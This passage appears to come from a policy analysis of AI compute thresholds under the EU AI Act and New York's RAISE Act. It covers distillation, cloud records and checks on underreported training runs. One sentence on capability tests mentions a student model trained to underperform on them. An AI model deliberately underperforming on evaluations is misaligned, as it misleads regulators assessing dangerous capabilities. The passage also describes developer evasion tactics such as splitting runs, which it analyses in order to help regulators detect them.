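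Any compute limit that caught such changes would also catch the hospital. A drafter could instead ask for a short notice from any company that publishes a model after deliberately weakening its safeguards or training it in a listed dangerous field, regardless of how much compute it used. This would apply to legitimate companies, such as security firms that want a model to discuss attacks freely, while criminals wouldn't file the notice.

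The main protection against them is the original developer's work before releasing the parameters, including testing modifications that take little compute to see what they unlock. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that a provider should be able to foresee the effects of many smaller ones and include them in its risk assessment. But only providers of systemic-risk models have to make that assessment. The developer of the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP model doesn't, although a modifier could take its model past the threshold by adding 12% more compute.

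## Counting distillation from designated models

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The European Commission counts the student's training compute but not the teacher's, so a student can come close to a designated model's abilities with a reported total far below 10^25 FLOP.

Most developers who distill models aren't trying to avoid a rule. Epoch AI reports that distillation is becoming standard practice at the leading companies because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used a large model called Behemoth as the teacher for its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models. A regulator therefore can't treat distillation as a sign of gaming, but it still has to decide whether the teacher's compute is relevant to assessing the student.

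### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary pre-training, the developer shows the model real text and adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The error at each position is

−log q(actual token)

where q is the probability that the model gave to that token. In distillation, the developer runs the same text through the teacher as well, and the error becomes

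−[p(1) log q(1) + p(2) log q(2) + ...]

Here p(1), p(2) and so on are the teacher's probabilities for each token in the vocabulary, and q(1), q(2) and so on are the student's. This error is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose a text begins "The doctor prescribed" and the next word is "penicillin". A student model trained on the text alone learns only that this word came next once. A good teacher model might give 30% to "antibiotics", 15% to "penicillin", 10% to "rest" and almost nothing to "gravel". The student then learns several sensible continuations from a single position, and roughly how common each one is. It would need many similar sentences of real text to learn as much, so a FLOP of distillation can add more capability than a FLOP of ordinary pre-training.

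This method needs the teacher's probabilities, or the raw scores (logits) behind them, and often only the teacher's owner has the full set. The other method needs only text, because the developer trains the student on the teacher's written answers to questions. Each token carries less information, but the answers can spell out reasoning that ordinary text leaves out, and any customer of a public interface can collect them. Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters, was trained this way on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

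Epoch AI classes a model's written answers as synthetic data and uses "distillation" only for learning from logits. Pistillo and Villalobos use the word for both. They also discuss two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained models demonstrate a task to a student, which may go on to surpass them. One such student needed about a tenth of the steps to match a model trained from scratch. In reincarnation, a developer reuses earlier models to speed up a new run. This took 10 to 15 times less compute when the aim was to match the earlier model, and 2 to 5 times less when the aim was to beat it.

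### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach a given capability level by up to about a factor of ten. The table lists the main results that they and Epoch AI cite.

| Student | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 3% of the training compute, 40% fewer parameters, 97% of the capabilities | Its teacher, BERT |
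| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller | Its teacher, BERT |
| Orca | 10 times less compute | ChatGPT, one of its teachers |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute | Its teacher, Llama 2 7B |
| Best MiniLLM students | 60% less compute | Undistilled models with the same performance |

The first four rows compare a student with its teacher. These comparisons are weak evidence of how much compute distillation saves unless the student is about as good as the teacher, because a small model trained from scratch also uses less compute than a large one. Only the DistilBERT result includes a measure of how much capability the student kept. The last row compares two models of equal performance, which is the comparison a regulator needs, and shows a 2.5-fold saving. The tenfold figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate. All five results date from 2024 or earlier and concern models far below the legal thresholds,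 so the saving for a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could be larger or smaller.

Pistillo and Villalobos use a measure called adjusted compute, the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. If distillation saves a factor of k and the student's own training took S, then

adjusted compute = k × S

A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has an adjusted compute of 1.25 × 10^25 if k is 2.5, and 5 × 10^25 if k is 10. Both are above the European threshold. A student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP has an adjusted compute of 7.5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on which estimate of k is right.

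### Three totals for the same student

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then uses 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training data with the teacher, and another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model on that data.

| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 6 × 10^24 | No |
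| Both of these and the teacher's training | 5.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The narrow count that Erben and colleagues propose would give the first total. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give the second, because they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but exempt the teacher's training. If the developer published the data, the Commission's total would fall to 5 × 10^24.

DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently. Its *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the compute count for a distilled model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. The published exemption suggests the opposite, and is safer for a provider to rely on than the firm's summary.

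Casper and colleagues would reach the third total, since they count the training of a teacher that the developer trained for the project. A developer that buys answers from another company's model would count the compute used to generate those answers, estimated if necessary, but not the compute the other company used to train the model. The training compute of a teacher that another developer has published for free would not count either. For the same student, their rule therefore gives 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer trained the teacher itself and about 6 × 10^24 if it bought the teacher's answers or downloaded the teacher.

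The method of distillation can affect the compute used more than the drafters may have expected. Training a dense student with 100 billion parameters on about 8.3 trillion tokens takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense teacher with a trillion parameters can write 500 billion tokens with 1 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer instead wanted the teacher's probabilities for all 8.3 trillion tokens, the teacher would have to process every one, which would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the student's own training.

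The Commission's exemption covers only the teacher's training, so its general rule would probably include this processing and bring the total to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The student would then be in the class even though none of the teacher's training is counted. A developer near the threshold could avoid this by using written answers, or probabilities for only part of the text.

### Who knows the teacher's compute

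A rule that counts the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total works only if someone can supply that figure, and whether anyone can depends on how the student's developer got access to the teacher.

| Situation | Who knows the teacher's training compute | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer distils its own released and designated model | The developer and the Commission | The developer |
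| A developer distils a teacher that it never releases | Only the developer | The developer, if the law reaches the teacher or asks about it |
| An outside firm distils another company's model through a public interface | The teacher's developer, and the Commission if it has designated the teacher | The outside firm can name the teacher, and the Commission can look up the figure or ask for it |

The developer of a designated model has already notified the Commission of the model's compute, so to apply a teacher rule, the Commission would only need to know which model taught the student.

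The student may already be in the class. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the student counts as later development of the designated teacher, the teacher's obligations apply to it whatever its own compute. That reading is plausible for a student that the developer makes by shrinking the teacher. It is much weaker for a student with its own large pre-training run, because the Commission treats that run as the start of a new model. The student in the example, with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, would probably be a separate model.

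Rules that count distillation are harder to apply when the teacher model is unreleased. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a lawyer's analysis for the firm Fenwick, describes a scenario in which a company trains a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never markets or uses it in the EU, and sells only a smaller student model there. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher "incognito" and note that the tactic's success depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and look for models that companies use only internally.

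The developer could argue that the AI Act's duties don't apply to a teacher model it uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) includes a recital that exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could also reply that a teacher whose outputs shape a commercial product is not a purely internal tool. It is unclear which argument would win, because a recital guides how a law is read but isn't itself a rule.

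Asking about the student avoids this dispute. A student that can generate text and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is normally a general-purpose model, and its provider must keep technical documentation of the training process for the Commission to request. Drafters could require that documentation to name each teacher and its compute. But the Act currently exempts a provider from the documentation duty if it publishes a student below 10^25 FLOP under a free and open-source licence. That provider must still publish a summary of the training content, so the teacher's name would be better placed there.

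### Distilling another company's model

When an outside firm distils a model through its public interface, neither company has all the relevant information. The teacher model's developer knows how much compute it used and can see which accounts sent unusual numbers of requests, but not how the answers were used. The student model's developer knows what went into its training data but probably not how much compute went into the teacher.

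Estimates are good enough for the smaller part of the count. If the outside firm collected 500 billion tokens and thinks the teacher has between 400 billion and a trillion parameters, generating them took between 4 × 10^23 and 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is then 5.4 to 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from the market price of compute.

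The teacher's training compute is much harder to estimate from outside. Epoch AI's estimates from test performance were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 operations at about 2.3 × 10^25, still above the threshold, but would put one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 below it. A rule could spare the outside firm this calculation if it depended only on whether the teacher is on the Commission's published list of designated models.

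Firms that distil without permission have a reason to hide it. A model's owner may forbid customers to train competing models on its answers, so a firm that disclosed the source model in a regulatory filing would be admitting a breach of contract. It could instead attribute similarities between the two models to training on web text, a great deal of which already comes from chatbots. The owner has a commercial interest in accusing a rival, and its usage logs record requests but not whether a customer used the answers for training.

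A regulator with the power to demand documents from both firms could compare the designated model's logs with the student's training data. It would not have to decide whether the copying was lawful, because permission does not affect the student's capabilities. Keeping the filing confidential would make an honest answer more likely, although a firm that expected a lawsuit might still stay silent.

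### The rule that New York dropped

New York's legislature did include distillation in its law. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the definition also included models distilled from such models if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

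Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^25 FLOP of training costs $7 million to $10 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 5 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twentieth to a fifteenth of the act's main threshold. The estimate dates from about 2024, and as compute gets cheaper, a developer could spend $5 million to train a larger student without being covered.

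In early January 2026 the National Law Review expected the planned amendments to keep distilled models in the definition, but the amendments appear to have dropped them. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it. Legislators introduced the bill on 6 January and the governor signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert. The new definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no mention of distillation.

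Davis Wright Tremaine adds that companies that only use other developers' models, including through a public interface, are not frontier developers. A firm that trains its own student model does more than use another developer's model, but the act would still not cover it unless training the student itself took more than 10^26 operations.

The effect is easiest to see if the example is made ten times larger, with a teacher at 5 × 10^26 and a student at 5 × 10^25. Under the original New York rule, the student would have been a frontier model because its training would cost about $35 million to $50 million. Under the amended act, it appears not to be one. The teacher's developer is a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but if it releases only the student, it probably doesn't have to publish a transparency report about the model it sells.

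### Counting the teacher without adding it up

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the gap, neither of which requires adding up compute. One is to cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, whether or not the developer released the teacher. The other is to divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute. They estimate that factor at ten, which would lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The table applies the rules to four invented pairs of models, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

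| Teacher's training, teacher's writing, student's training | Commission's count | Count that adds the teacher | Student covered if the teacher is | Threshold of 10^24 for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1, 5 | Not covered (6) | Covered (56) | Covered | Covered |
| 50, 0.01, 0.5 | Not covered (0.51) | Covered (50.51) | Covered | Not covered |
| 8, 0.5, 3 | Not covered (3.5) | Covered (11.5) | Not covered | Covered |
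| 3, 0.2, 1.5 | Not covered (1.7) | Not covered (4.7) | Not covered | Covered |

The lower threshold is the easiest to apply, because the regulator only needs to know that the developer used distillation. But it also covers the fourth student, which learned from a modest teacher and resembles no designated model.

Pistillo and Villalobos expected little extra work for regulators because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. That number has certainly grown. They also concede that distillation takes few enough resources to spread quickly, since a team of six developed Orca.

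Each rule can be evaded in a different way. A developer could get around the teacher rule by using three teachers at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each instead of one at 2.7 × 10^25, so that none passes the threshold. It could also use the designated teacher to train a smaller model, which then trains the student. To prevent both, the rule would have to count all teachers together and follow the chain back at least one more step.

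Following every chain of teachers back to its beginning would be worse. Many new models learn from text that older models wrote, so if each student's total included the full compute of its teachers and their teachers, almost every model would eventually pass 10^25. A drafter could prevent this by counting a teacher only if its outputs made up a substantial share of the student's training data, such as a tenth. In the main example, the teacher's text is only about 6% of the student's 8.3 trillion tokens, so a one-tenth cutoff would leave the teacher out. That might be too generous, because data from a strong teacher can matter far more than its share of the text.

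### Small and weak students

The second student in the table shows why the Commission might not want to count teachers' compute at all. The student took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a twentieth of the European threshold, but adding its teacher's compute puts it at more than five times the threshold. Its developer would then have to meet the same evaluation and security requirements as the teacher's developer. A company that wanted a small model for a phone might instead train a worse one from scratch, which would make no one safer.

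Only general-purpose models can be in the systemic-risk class, so a student that just sorts emails or transcribes speech is excluded, however large its teacher. A student trained with less than 10^23 FLOP usually isn't general-purpose either. The hard cases are general-purpose students trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

Combining the two proposals would remove many of them. If distillation saves at most a factor of ten, a student trained with less than 10^24 FLOP is no better than a model trained from scratch with less than 10^25, which the law already leaves out of the class. A rule could therefore presume that a student belongs in the class only if its teacher was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and the student itself with more than 10^24. This rule would cover only the first student in the table. But a developer could escape it by staying under just one of the two figures, for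 example by using a teacher trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A capability test could deal with student models that this presumption catches by mistake, through the AI Act's existing procedure for rebutting the compute presumption. According to Orrick, the Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold and what else affects its capabilities. For a distilled model, it should consider the student's and the teacher's compute separately, because a total of 5.6 × 10^25 that comes mostly from training the teacher would overstate the student's capabilities.

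A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, but for a distilled model, the teacher's score provides a useful comparison. The Commission can run the same tests on the student and the teacher, with the same software and the same compute for each answer. If the teacher scores 90% on a test of finding weaknesses in software, a student that scores 85% has inherited most of that skill, while one that scores 30% probably hasn't, unless its developer trained it to underperform.

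The comparison should test each dangerous skill separately, since a student may keep one skill and lose many others. It should also cover refusals, because a student trained only on the teacher's answers about mathematics and programming may have had no examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request.

The test is easiest to run when the teacher has a public interface, because the Commission can buy access to it. This is also the case where the compute is hardest to learn. If the developer never released the teacher, the Commission would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power that clearly extends to unreleased models. Without either, it could still compare the student with the strongest models on the market.

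The Commission could also use that comparison as evidence for individually designating a strong student with a small compute total. Even without such a decision, a model is in the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. Harned expects this to defeat some attempts to use a student to stay out of the class. But when the Commission published its guidelines, it left the tests to be specified in later legislation. Until a provider knows which tests count and what score puts a model level with the most advanced ones, it can claim in good faith that its student falls short.

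## Finding split and underreported training runs

The counting rules described so far depend on figures that developers calculate themselves, and reviewers at the European Commission's AI Office have to judge whether those figures are complete and correct. Erben and colleagues distinguish between providers that declare a model but understate its compute and providers that never declare the model at all. Splitting the training makes both problems harder to spot, because no single record then shows a run above the threshold.

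### Splitting in time, among cloud providers and among companies

Suppose a model takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer could split the work over time by running three jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP one after another, each starting from the parameters the previous job saved. It could also split the work among several cloud providers, or among legal entities, with a different company in its group renting the chips for each part.

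Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider splitting a training run over time the most straightforward and economical approach, because the developer changes the logistics but little of the technical work. They compare it with a way of avoiding bank reports, as do Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report. Investigators call this structuring, and researchers now use the same word for splitting training runs.

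Training is harder to split than cash in one respect. Separate cash deposits don't depend on each other, but a second training job can't continue the first without the parameters the first produced. In the usual 16-bit format, a model with 100 billion parameters fills about 200 gigabytes, and a developer who splits the run between cloud providers has to move that file from one to the next.

The European cumulative count already covers split training runs, because it adds up all the computation that feeds one model, wherever and whenever it took place. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider whose number of chips changed during training calculates each period separately and adds the results. Three jobs of 4 × 10^24 operations therefore come to 1.2 × 10^25, whether the developer used one cloud account or three. Dividing the work among organisations doesn't help the developer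 much either. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium that puts it on the market, the Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the provider.

Splitting a training run therefore helps a European developer only if it also leaves some of the parts out of its report, which is evasion rather than avoidance. The main exception is a chain of separate firms that each make a modification too small to count. California's rule is weaker here because it counts the compute each company used itself.

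A reviewer can apply the European rule by working backwards from the released model. The developer should be able to name the parameter file the last training job started from, the job that produced that file, and the company and chips that ran it. The reviewer repeats this for each earlier job until reaching one that started from random numbers, then adds up the compute used for all the jobs and for generating any private synthetic data. A starting file that no reported job produced is a better lead than a suspiciously low total.

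### What one cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues used interviews, privacy policies and other public information to list the records that cloud providers hold. The table adapts their list to a compute review.

| Record | Does the cloud provider have it? | What a reviewer can learn | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, billing addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who rented the chips | Yes, much of it |
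| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines worked on one job, and roughly how hard | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip was | At some providers | A closer estimate of the compute | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
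| Code, data and training settings | No | Which model the work belonged to | Not applicable |

The billing record for rented chips is the most useful evidence, because the customer can't easily change it. But it gives only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may also use the chips to answer users' requests or leave them idle.

To find split or underreported training runs, a cloud provider has to recognise training when it happens. Heim and colleagues cite software that classified AI workloads with 95% accuracy using data from individual machines. They warn that the tests took place in more controlled conditions than a commercial data centre's, and that a 5% error rate may be too high. A cloud provider that misclassified 5% of 1,000 harmless jobs would send the regulator 50 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real cases.

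Cloud providers don't normally look at a customer's code, so they can't tell which model a job belonged to. Some newer chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove a fact about a job, such as how much compute it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues note that nobody has fully tested this in commercial use.

### What only shared records would show

Suppose a developer rents 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips from each of two cloud providers for 60 days and runs them at 40% of their peak speed. Each provider can work out that its customer used about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each could truthfully tell a regulator that it hosted no run above 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, but only someone with both providers' records can see that.

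Seferis and Fist conclude that regulators could probably detect this kind of splitting. Their method requires cloud providers to check customers' identities, keep basic data on each job, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, possibly with coded identifiers instead of names. They say this reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, Europe and China would have to agree on it. The American executive order of 2023 directed cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models, but it left out domestic customers and is no longer in force.

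A central register would have to record jobs well below the legal threshold. If cloud providers reported only jobs above 10^25 FLOP, neither half of the example would appear, but both would if the reporting limit were 10^24. A customer reaches that lower limit with about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly 1,000 H100s for a month, so the register would also include many companies that only run chatbots. Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer that would pass 10^25 in two months at its current rate is worth questioning even if it stops after one month.

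The register would also need to record who owns each customer. If it gave every account its own identifier, three subsidiaries of one developer would appear as three unrelated customers. Erben and colleagues suggest that identity checks could cover a customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners, as anti-money-laundering checks do.

Some of Seferis and Fist's assumptions fit the largest models better than those near the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They expect fewer than ten cloud providers to be able to host the training of a leading model. More companies could probably host a run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs only about 5,000 H100s for two months. For comparison, xAI had 100,000 in one cluster in July 2024. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, and count their method as a success if it forces an evader to take three years or more. That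 is reasonable if the aim is to keep an evader away from the frontier, but a developer that only wants to avoid paperwork may be willing to wait.

Researchers disagree about how well such a scheme would work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the scheme relies on every cloud provider correctly classifying the work on its own chips, and fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect training runs split among cloud providers to be hard to detect unless the providers share information, and found that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that training above the current legal thresholds is feasible on widely dispersed hardware.

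The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, is more optimistic about detection. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several methods together make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. But those methods include inspections under an international agreement, and the powers listed in the Commission's guidelines don't include inspecting a data centre.

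The Commission's legal reach is also limited, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the records and submit them as proof. The Commission could also ask the developer for its invoices. Neither approach gives an independent record when the developer owns its chips or belongs to the same group as the cloud provider.

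### Two estimates of the same run

A provider can estimate its compute from its hardware (C = N × L × H × U) or from its model's architecture (C ≈ 6 × P × D). For 5,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives

C = 5,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

At 38% utilisation, the same chips would perform about 9.7 × 10^24 operations over the same 60 days. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation.

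| Average utilisation | Compute from 5,000 H100s in 60 days | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 38% | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10^25 | Yes |

The threshold falls at about 39% utilisation, so a developer could change whether a run crosses it by averaging over slightly different days. Chips fall short of their peak mainly because they wait for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Breakdowns are a much weaker excuse for low utilisation. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues estimate that the loss of utilisation was only about 1%.

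The peak speed also depends on the number format. The 989 trillion FLOP per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and chips that support 8-bit arithmetic typically run it about twice as fast. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the developer in the example trained in 8-bit and achieved 40% of the 8-bit peak, the true total would be about 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP. A reviewer should ask which format the developer used, and whether it measured utilisation against the peak for that format.

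The six in the architecture formula is the approximate number of operations a training step takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the text, takes about two. The backward pass, in which the developer's software calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

Under the Commission's 30% margin, a report of 9.7 × 10^24 is compatible with a true total between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training has finished. The margin doesn't entitle a provider to pick the lowest number in the range. Once training is over, the provider has measured its utilisation, so the measured figure should replace the forecast.

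Erben and colleagues recommend that the regulator rely mainly on the hardware estimate. It is simple, works for any training method, and reveals less about a developer's trade secrets. They would accept cluster-wide averages, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes and logs for individual chips would be unwieldy.

### Checking a reported figure

Suppose a developer reports 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the 5,000 chips, 60 days and 38% above. The reviewer can make five checks, starting with the most precise.

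The developer's documents describe a dense model with 140 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which gives an architecture estimate of 1.09 × 10^25. That estimate is right only if the chips averaged about 43% of their peak speed. The 12% gap between the two estimates is well within the 30% margin, and Erben and colleagues expect the two methods to differ by at most a factor of two. The gap isn't evidence of a false report, but it is a reason for the reviewer to ask for the measured utilisation.

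Erben and colleagues give a difference of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible one. That is much too loose a test near a threshold, because a developer could then report 9.7 × 10^24 for a model that took 9 × 10^25. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a written explanation of any gap above twofold. The gap could be an innocent mistake, because the formula should include only the parameters active for each token, and using the total for a mixture-of-experts model could give a figure many times too high.

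This check can miss false numbers that are consistent with each other, because the developer supplies the numbers for both estimates. It also misses any job that the developer left out of both.

**Reviewers can compare the chip-hours billed with those reported.** The reported run used 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer's cloud invoices for the period total 8.1 million. At 38% utilisation, the extra 0.9 million chip-hours amount to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The developer might have used them for exploratory experiments, which the Commission exempts, or for a training stage it didn't report. The reviewer can ask for the list of jobs that used those hours and check whether any produced parameters or data for the released model.

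Invoices can't show work on the developer's own chips or at a cloud provider the developer didn't mention. The reviewer should also ask for affiliates' invoices and compare them with the developer's public statements about its computing resources.

The AI Act requires a model's technical documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 7.2 million chip-hours take at most about 5 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, and 8.1 million take about 5.7. Servers and cooling add an amount that varies by site. Energy figures can therefore expose a report that is wrong by half, but they can't settle a dispute over 12%. They are even less useful for distinguishing 38% from 40% utilisation, because a chip's power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work it does.

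Electricity use can also help to find training that a developer has declared as something else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in a whole facility's power use. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That result assumes that the operator did not try to hide the training and that the meter took at least two readings a second. The method would need testing in a real data centre before anyone could assume the same results there. It detects training but does not measure how many FLOP the training used.

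A reviewer can compare the developer's figure with Epoch AI's estimates, which are free and don't require the developer's cooperation. But estimates inferred from test performance are off by an average factor of 2.2. If Epoch AI estimated this way that the model took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, that would be consistent with anything from 6.8 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25, a range that includes the developer's figure. An estimate of 5 × 10^25 would be much harder to reconcile with the developer's report.

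An outside estimate also isn't fully independent if it relies on the developer's own figures. If Epoch AI works from the parameter and token counts that the developer published, any false count will distort its estimate. The estimates are most useful for choosing which developers to question, such as those behind the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule out.

One check is to compare a model's scores on standard tests with those of models with similar reported compute. Researchers can roughly forecast a model's scores from its compute, and Erben and colleagues suggest also inferring compute from scores, including for spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold. If a model performs like others trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but its developer reports 9.7 × 10^24, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

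A model can be more capable than its reported compute suggests for several lawful reasons. The developer may have found a better method, distilled a stronger model whose training it needn't count, or done more reasoning training. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than before, so checking reported compute against ability would have put honest developers under suspicion. The check can also miss real underreporting, because a developer that wasted compute on a poor method has an ordinary model despite a large total.

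If all five checks agree with the report, the reviewer has no case that the developer underreported, even if the reported figure is only 3% below the threshold. If the invoices and the architecture estimate both give 1.1 × 10^25, as they do here, the developer has to explain two separate discrepancies. Logs showing 43% utilisation would be stronger evidence, because a developer that had those logs and reported 38% wasn't using its best judgement.

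### What a cluster of models just below 10^25 could prove

A regulator might also check whether too many reports fall just under the threshold. With only a few dozen models, this test can show much less than the bank studies did.

Suppose the regulator knows the compute of 40 models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and that without gaming they would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 2 × 10^24 as between 2 and 4 × 10^24. About two of the 40 should then fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. Five or more would fall there by chance only about 4% of the time, so five would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two of those five would probably have been there anyway, and the test can't identify which.

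The result would be weaker if the regulator chose the band after seeing where the models fell. The band is also narrower than the possible error in the reported figures. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 could really be at 7 or 11 × 10^24 and still be within the Commission's margin.

Even a real cluster just below the threshold wouldn't prove that anyone had filed a false report, because a developer may lawfully plan a smaller run to stay under it. Comparing the assumptions behind the reports would be more informative. If developers just below 10^25 assumed an average utilisation of 35%, while those far from the threshold assumed 45% on similar chips, the first group may have chosen its assumptions to keep its estimates under the threshold. With five models in the group, that difference would still justify only a closer look at each.

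### What the Commission can do

Besides requesting information and imposing fines, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to require measures from a provider, up to recalling a model from the market. It has promised to keep trade secrets confidential, which matters because the architecture estimate relies on details that developers rarely publish.

The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026. A request about compute is most useful if it covers everything that could have contributed to the model: the chain of parameter files back to the start, the measured utilisation, and the invoices of every cloud provider and affiliate. If the question is narrower, such as how much compute the main run used, a developer can answer truthfully and leave out the other compute. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer that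 underreports and then defends the figure risks a second penalty.

When the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. A developer that hides a run for a year has therefore been in breach of its duties for that year.

The maximum fine is €15 million for developers with a worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €100 million and would pay €10 million to meet the duties. If it underreports and the Commission finds out, it pays up to €25 million, because it must still meet the duties on top of the fine. Underreporting therefore has a lower expected cost unless the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is above 40%. For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion and the same compliance costs,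 the maximum fine is €60 million, so a chance above about 14% is enough to make underreporting more expensive.

The fines therefore deter large companies more than small ones, although the developers most likely to be near the European threshold are some way behind the leaders. A recall or the loss of customers' trust could cost a small developer more than the fine. Otherwise, the Commission has to rely on a good chance of detection to deter small developers.

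Reports from employees can raise the chance of detection with less effort than any of the technical checks. When a developer splits a run, each cloud provider and affiliate may accurately record its own part, but the engineers who join the parts know about the whole run. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues want employees of both developers and cloud providers to be able to report anonymously through secure channels, and want those who give their names to have confidentiality and protection from retaliation. They leave it to the authorities to decide whether the directive already does enough. Many of the engineers who train the largest models work in the United States or China, where a European directive probably gives them little protection.
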